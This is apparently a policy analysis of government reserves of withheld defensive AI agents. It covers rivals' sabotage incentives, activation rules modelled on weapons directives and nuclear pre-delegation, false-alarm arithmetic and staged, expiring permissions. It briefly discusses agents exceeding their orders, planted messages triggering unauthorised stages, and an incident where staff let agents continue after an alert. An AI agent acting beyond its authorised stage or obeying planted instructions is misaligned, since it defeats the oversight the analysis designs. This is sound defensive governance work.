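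The milder measures are also easy to confuse with accidents because they are secret. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. A state that doesn't know its run was sabotaged will probably start another, while a state whose run fails by accident may blame a rival and retaliate. They answer that both sides' readiness to sabotage should be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack, but this won't help a victim who can't tell an attack from a fault.

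Researchers also disagree about how likely preventive war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the estimates and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) treat the risk of preventive war as a reason for states not to race towards AI that could outperform people at every mental task. They think such a war is particularly plausible when a state can't, or won't, credibly promise not to dominate others. They prefer cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence.

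MAIM deals with bids for world dominance, and a 3,000-chip reserve for defending public bodies is a much smaller matter. But the rival decides what looks threatening, and its options depend on how much the owner has already built. If the owner has only a tool model, the rival has time to watch. Converting the model might take months, and the rival could try to spoil the training run if it noticed one. Scher and colleagues similarly worry that, under their own treaty, existing chips might let a country break out too quickly for others to intervene. They estimate that a country without chips or the industry that makes them might need a decade or more.

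If the owner has a finished agent, the rival may have only hours between seeing it leave storage and facing it. That gives the rival a reason to act early, perhaps before any crisis. The agent would be hard to destroy because it fits on a few drives and the owner can hide copies, so the rival would more likely attack the chips that run it, their power supply or the lines to the defended networks. Extra copies protect the reserve against sabotage, but each one makes it harder for the owner to show that the agent is locked away.

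### Whether visibility calms rivals or provokes them

The choice facing a frightened rival can be written as a rough inequality. Let $L$ be the harm it expects if the owner fields the agent against it without provocation, $p$ the chance it gives that event, $s$ the share of the danger that a preventive attack would remove, and $c$ the cost of the attack, including retaliation. The rival has a reason to attack if

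$$s\,p\,L > c.$$

Suppose $L$ is 100 and $c$ is 10, measured in the same unit. If a preventive attack would remove 30 per cent of the danger ($s$), the rival has a reason to attack only when it puts $p$ above about 33 per cent. If the owner reveals where the chips are and $s$ doubles to 60 per cent, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent. A rival that puts $p$ at 25 per cent would then have a reason to attack that it did not have before the disclosure.

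A high score on an outside test can raise $L$, especially if the test measures breaking into networks. Publishing a site's location raises $s$. Believable evidence that the agent is locked lowers $p$, as do physical limits on what it can reach. Sharing chips with commercial users may raise $c$, because an attack would also hurt those users and anger their governments. But sharing would put civilian services at risk, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites to reduce such damage.

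With the methods available in late 2026, an owner can show that an agent is capable much more convincingly than it can show that the agent is not in use. Advertising a locked agent is therefore more likely to alarm a hostile state than to calm it. Showing rivals a tool model is more promising, because they have more time to react and less reason to strike first. The owner still has to limit activities that rivals could mistake for preparing an attack, such as training on foreign networks.

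Hiding the reserve completely is risky too. If a rival discovers it through a spy or a leak, as happened with the American submarine tracking, the rival will wonder what else the owner has hidden and may put $p$ much higher than before. A government could acknowledge that the reserve exists, describe its defensive purpose and the limits on its connections, and invite checks on those limits, while keeping its location and fastest activation time secret. Rivals would then be less sure how soon the reserve could respond, so it would deter them less.

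That loss may be acceptable for a defensive system. A nuclear hedge is mainly meant to deter, so it fails if it deters nobody, but a defensive agent can still stop an intruder who does not know it exists.

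## Deciding who may activate the reserve, and on what evidence

A defensive agent in storage does nothing until somebody switches it on. In the ministry example, officials had at most two and three-quarter hours to decide, and they could easily spend much of that time working out whose decision it was. An activation rule settles this in advance, and it has to fix five things:

1. Who decides, and who takes over if that person doesn't answer.
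2. What evidence they need.
3. How long they have, and what happens when the time runs out.
4. Which networks the agent may enter, and what it may change there.
5. Who can switch it off, and when it stops without anyone's order.

The thresholds that Ward-Jackson and McBride propose for Europe deal mainly with the second. Armed forces have decades of experience with all five because they own weapons with automatic modes that stay off until someone orders them turned on.

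### Weapons that wait for an order

Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them. Crews set rules in advance for the kinds of target it may engage, and normally a person approves each shot. An automatic setting, meant for attacks too fast or too large for people to handle, lets the system fire at anything that matches the rules until somebody stops it. One key cuts off all firing. Because the crew can decide beforehand what the system may fire at, they have less to decide in an emergency.

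The Patriot, a land-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, shows how such arrangements can fail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, by later accounts, another unit tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. Its crew obeyed an order to make the launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired without further instruction and killed the pilot of a US Navy jet.

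In the first case, people acted on bad evidence that they had no time to check. In the second, an order that everyone understood as preparation activated the system. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found in 2005 that crews had learned to trust the software. That habit suited a heavy missile attack, but in that campaign coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, so nearly everything on the radar was friendly.

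Leaving the decision to a person is not enough either. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The cruiser's captain gave the order. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed it was diving towards them.

The owner of an AI reserve who promises that the agent cannot act without approval will have difficulty proving it to outsiders. The same problem arose with South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed for the border with North Korea. Press reports in 2007 described an automatic mode in which the gun could fire by itself, but the manufacturer said in 2010 that the gun could not do this. Outsiders had no good way to check, since the difference may be only a software setting and the gun looks the same either way.

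### Directive 3000.09 and its waiver

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which defines them as weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, goes through the January 2023 text line by line in *NOTEWORTHY*.

Most such weapons need two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding, and three officials must approve each time. Before fielding, they check that operators have clear procedures for turning functions on and off, that somebody will monitor the weapon for changes that could make it fail, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get operator input before continuing.

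The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this review. An operator must supervise them, and they must target equipment, not people. If they defend bases or crewed ships, they must also be countering attacks that are urgent or overwhelming in number. So the Pentagon already accepts that a fast attack justifies lighter approval, if the task is narrow and someone can intervene.

Under the directive, fielding includes making a weapon *available* for operational use, and excludes only tests, exercises and experiments. If the owner of an AI reserve adopted these rules, a locked agent that operators could activate in two hours would probably count as fielded already. The senior review would then take place when the owner set up the reserve rather than during an attack, which seems the right order. However, a weapon needs fresh approval, before development and again before fielding, if its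 algorithms, tasks or expected opponents change substantially. An owner who replaced the agent every four months could face six reviews a year.

But the directive doesn't apply to autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, so an agent that defends networks falls outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the next version should cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. That would bring in any military agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction, but probably not one that only resets passwords.

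In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Under the 2012 version, three named officials could jointly request a waiver. Since 2023, any one of four officials can request it. Scharre describes the clause as a way around the whole approval process. Human Rights Watch criticises the waiver and the lack of openness around the reviews. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through a review, and in January 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Outsiders therefore know little about how the review or the waiver works in practice.

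Congress has since added a check. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. It sets no maximum duration. In the ministry example the attack lasts five hours, so a notice like this could expose misuse afterwards but not prevent it.

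On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried revision, including shorter testing and less room for human judgement. No revised version seems to have become public by early December.

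Congress may set some of the review's content itself. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee voted in June to write the review into law. The committee's text would also require a way for operators to intervene or end an attack, records of how the system chose its targets, and a register of failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

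Meanwhile the Pentagon is speeding up approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September order on counter-drone weapons, and *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued it in corrected form in November. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation, and officials can grant time-limited approvals while the paperwork continues. If a request goes unanswered for 30 days, the person who made it must tell the secretary's office.

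The order doesn't change the rules for using these weapons in operations, but an activation rule could include a similar provision. The order assigns responsibility when an official doesn't answer, which many procedures fail to do. A reserve would need a time limit of minutes instead of days. For example, if the first official hasn't answered within 15 minutes, authority could pass to a named deputy.

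### Authority given in advance

Nuclear planners faced a harder version of the same problem, because a surprise attack might kill the president before anyone could ask for orders. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and they had no time or means to reach him, an arrangement known as pre-delegation. Britain has a related practice, in which each new prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of its missile submarines, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government.

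Pre-delegation lets leaders set the conditions for use before an attack, when they have time to think calmly and take advice. But it increases the number of people who can make a terrible mistake, and the officer who uses the authority will have to judge the evidence alone during an attack, with poor communications. Eisenhower's arrangement was also secret, so it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it.

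The case for pre-delegation is stronger for a defensive agent. If a duty officer wrongly orders an agent to search 20 public bodies for an intruder, some services may stop for a morning, and the officer can reverse the order. Pre-delegation would also save the ministry most of the hour that the decision takes. The case weakens quickly as the agent's powers grow. An officer who could order it into foreign networks would have authority closer to what Eisenhower delegated.

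### Clauses that respond to a rival

AI companies have also written triggers into their safety policies, but these allow a company to loosen its own limits in response to a competitor's actions rather than an attack.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI committed to confirming first that the risks had changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, determining that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeping its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 has a weaker commitment to pause development than earlier versions. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it had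 no significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's trigger is easier for outsiders to check, because a release is a public event and customers can test the safeguards. Anthropic's trigger depends on who is ahead, which is difficult to know if companies have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell, as Mills reported. In both cases, the company that would benefit from loosening its limits also judges whether the condition has been met.

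If several developers had clauses like OpenAI's, one careless release could lead all the others to lower their standards. The second developer would relax its standards a little, the third would compare itself with the second, and so on, though none would go as low as the first. A reserve with this kind of trigger would have a similar fault. A government that promised to field its agent whenever a rival fielded one would let the rival decide when to activate the reserve, even if the rival's agent was only guarding hospitals.

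Military planners are considering the same reasoning. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, has a new chapter on the future. The chapter suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told reporters that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The chapter is a forecast and gives no threshold, but it treats a rival's abilities, even without an attack, as a possible reason to change the rules.

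It would be safer to activate the reserve because of what has happened to the networks it defends than because a rival has a new model. A rival's new model could still be a reason to test the reserve again or replace the agent.

### A company, a government or both

The company that built the agent knows best how it behaves and can start it fastest. But it also has customers, shareholders and competitors to consider, and it has no legal right to enter a ministry's network without permission. A government has the authority, and voters can remove it, but it may lack the engineers to run the agent. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, observes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that American security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own.

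Requiring two keyholders to agree before activating the reserve would guard against misuse by either. Britain and the United States did this with the Thor nuclear missiles stationed in England from 1958 to 1963, which required a British officer and an American officer to turn separate keys. But a second keyholder adds delay and makes it more likely that nobody can act. If officials can reach each keyholder within an hour 95 per cent of the time, and the keyholders' availability is independent, they can reach both within an hour only about 90 per cent of the time. An attacker could also disable the reserve by distracting either keyholder.

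American policy now rules out letting a company hold a key to military and intelligence systems. The presidential memorandum of June instructs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that national security personnel depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. The policy stems from a dispute with Anthropic. Liang reports that in February and March the Pentagon took unprecedented coercive action against the company after it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance.

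Under the policy, a supplier could not switch off the defence during an attack. But the developer also could not stop an agent that began to exceed its orders, even though its staff are the people most likely to understand why. The government could keep sole authority to start the agent while giving the developer's engineers a direct line to an official who can stop it. That would seem consistent with the memorandum, because the company could warn but not act. The memorandum also requires agencies to begin setting up a reserve of AI specialists from outside government, who could help with this, though someone would need to decide when to call them in.

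Arrangements since September leave open who could order a withheld model into use to defend somebody else. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary and, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, which are ways for a company to supervise itself.

The next day Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a military command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* gives a target date of 1 October 2027. The president can create the command without new legislation but must notify Congress within 60 days, and its commander would need Senate confirmation. The office leading the project concentrates on strategy, budgets and purchasing. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets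 near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the office has since set near-term deadlines for the work. The command would deal mostly with drones and other unmanned vehicles, so a civilian ministry under cyber attack could not count on its help.

### How many activations would be mistaken

Whoever has the authority will usually be looking at a false alarm, because real attacks that justify the reserve are rare. Suppose a monitoring system judges every day whether such an attack has begun. It catches 95 per cent of real attacks, and it raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of quiet days. If $b$ is the share of days on which an attack begins, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of activations that would be mistaken is

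$$\frac{(1-b)f}{(1-b)f+bd}.$$

With one attack a year, there are 10 attacks and 3,640 quiet days in ten years. On average, the system catches 9.5 of the attacks and raises 36.4 false alarms. If officials activated the reserve on every alarm, about 79 per cent of activations would be mistakes, even though the monitoring is right on 99 per cent of quiet days. The Patriot crews in Iraq were in a similar position, with a few enemy missiles among thousands of friendly flights.

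Now suppose the rule requires a second sign from a separate source, which confirms 90 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of false alarms. The table shows the results over ten years, and all its rates are assumptions.

| Real attacks | Evidence required | Attacks answered | Mistaken activations | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One sign | 9.5 | 36.4 | 79% |
| 10 | Two independent signs | 8.6 | 0.7 | 8% |
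| 10 | Two signs that sometimes share a fault | 8.6 | 9.6 | 53% |
| 1 | One sign | 0.95 | 36.5 | 97% |
| 1 | Two independent signs | 0.86 | 0.7 | 46% |

Requiring a second sign prevents nearly all the mistaken activations but misses about one more attack in ten years. This depends on the signs being independent. In the third row, a quarter of the false alarms have a cause that also produces the second sign, such as a clock error that corrupts the logs both systems read, and more than half of the activations are mistaken. A useful second sign comes from a separate source, such as an intruder touching a decoy, a telephone call to the staff of the affected office, or traffic that the internet provider can see leaving the building. An intruder with administrator access can falsify the ministry's logs but would find it much harder to falsify the provider's.

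Nuclear warning systems also check one sensor against another that works by a different method. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that an attack would begin with so few and reported a malfunction. Ground radar never detected any missiles. The satellite system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

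The second sign also takes time. In the ministry example, the locked agent had an hour and 45 minutes to spare out of four hours. A 90-minute confirmation would leave 15 minutes, and a two-hour confirmation would make the reserve 15 minutes late.

How much evidence to demand depends on what a mistake costs. If activating during a real attack prevents harm $H$, a mistaken activation does harm $C$, and $P$ is the chance that the attack is real, activation is worthwhile when

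$$P\,H > (1-P)\,C.$$

After one sign in the first example, $P$ is about 21 per cent, so $H$ must be nearly four times $C$. After two independent signs, $P$ is about 92 per cent, so $H$ need only be a twelfth of $C$. Officials could therefore let the agent read files after one sign, since a mistake would do little harm, but require two signs before it changes every password in a government department.

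These numbers apply to an attacker who isn't trying to cause false alarms. A rival might trigger false alarms deliberately, to learn how the reserve responds or to wear down the people who run it. Officials who have seen four false alarms for every real one will be slower to believe the next alarm.

### When both sides hold a reserve

Two governments with reserves can frighten each other into activating them. Waltz raised a similar objection to nuclear disarmament, arguing that disarmed powers would race to rearm, but a race to activate reserves could develop in hours.

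A simple model shows what drives it. Suppose activating costs a government $K$, in disruption, accidents and damaged relations, whatever the other side does. Waiting costs nothing if the other side also waits, but $D$ if the other side has activated first. A government that puts the chance of this at $q$ has a reason to activate if

$$qD > K.$$

If $K$ is 10 and $D$ is 50, the threshold is 20 per cent. Neither government wants a confrontation, and both would be better off waiting. But in a crisis each may well think there is a 20 per cent chance that the other will activate its reserve, especially if it suspects that the other is making the same calculation. Once one of them does activate, that seems to confirm the other's fear.

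False alarms make this worse. If each government requires two independent signs, each activates by mistake about 0.7 times in ten years. If each also activates whenever it sees the other do so, a mistake by either sets off both, which happens about once every seven years. The government that activated by mistake could then treat the other's response as confirmation that it was under attack all along. To prevent this, a rule can state that a rival's activation never counts as one of the two signs.

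Governments often won't be able to tell whether a rival has activated its reserve, because running an agent looks much like running other software. This stops one activation from automatically causing another, but it also means that a government can't be sure during a crisis that its rival hasn't activated, so $q$ never falls to zero.

The model depends most on $D$, the loss from being second to activate. If the rival's agent can only protect the rival's own hospitals and ministries, the second side loses very little and has no reason to race. If the agent can break into other countries' networks, the first side to activate might disable the other's reserve before it starts. Most real agents will fall between these two cases. Even a purely defensive agent might worry a rival if it protected its owner well enough to make the owner think it could safely attack by other means.

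### Staging, scope, hotlines and expiry

Activation can happen in stages. The table shows an example rule for the ministry's reserve, with illustrative time limits.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence | Who orders it | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Run on isolated chips | One sign | Duty officer | 12 hours |
| Look | Read logs and files on listed networks | One sign | Duty officer | 24 hours |
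| Contain | Close named accounts and isolate single machines | Two independent signs | Named official or deputy | 24 hours |
| Repair | Change credentials and systems across a network | Two independent signs and the consent of the network's owner | Minister or deputy | 72 hours |

Staging recovers much of the time spent waiting for the second sign. If staff finished each step before starting the next, a confirmation lasting an hour and a half would bring the total to three and three-quarter hours. If they load the agent and connect it with read-only access during the confirmation, it is ready to contain the intruder after two and three-quarter hours, with an hour and a quarter to spare. False alarms would lead staff to connect the agent to read files three or four times a year, about as often as the drills, and operators would learn something each time.

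The stages must be technically separate, or they will fail as the Patriot's did. If an agent already holds the password for the repair stage and is only instructed not to use it, one mistake or one planted message could lead it to start that stage. Each stage needs its own short-lived credentials. The agent's findings also shouldn't serve as the second sign, because the agent reads logs that the intruder may have altered.

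Narrow scope is the best remedy for the race because it reduces $D$ directly. If fixed lines and limited credentials convinced a rival that the agent could not leave its owner's networks, $D$ might fall from 50 to 12, and the rival would then have to be 83 per cent sure of being second before it had a reason to activate. If $D$ fell below 10, the rival would never have a reason to activate. However, it is difficult to convince a rival that the agent is confined. Narrow scope also weakens defence, since an agent that cannot follow an intruder onto a supplier's network may remove it from the owner's network but leave it on the supplier's.

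A hotline is cheap and helps most when the problem is a misunderstanding. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A government could use such a line to announce a drill, or to ask whether a criminal group working from the other's territory was acting alone. It helps little against a deliberate attack, because the attacking government would send the same reassurances. Messages can also fail to reach the people who need them. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar operators, and the alert reached President Yeltsin. An AI hotline should therefore connect to the people who watch the alerts as well as to ministers, on equipment separate from the networks under attack.

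Automatic expiry limits the damage from a mistake that nobody notices or wants to admit. When the time runs out, the agent could go back to only reading files, so that the network would still be watched if an intruder waited for the deadline. Renewal should require new evidence and a signature from someone other than the person who gave the original order. Otherwise officials will renew out of habit, and after a few months the reserve will become a deployment that nobody decided on.

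Stopping the agent early should be easier than starting it. The ministry might require a named official's order to start the containment stage but let any operator, or the owner of any affected network, halt it. Some halts will be mistaken, and an intruder may try to cause one, so the ministry needs a quick way to check who gave the order and resume. Even so, a wrongful halt does harm only during a real attack. The OpenAI incident in July showed the harm that can follow when staff see an alert and let the agents continue.

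An activated reserve also needs someone to monitor it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by Congress's audit office of officials working on 10 military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The Pentagon division that helps teach its guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February. If nobody were assigned to monitor a reserve, its owner would probably discover the gap during the first real activation, even if the rule for switching it off were excellent.
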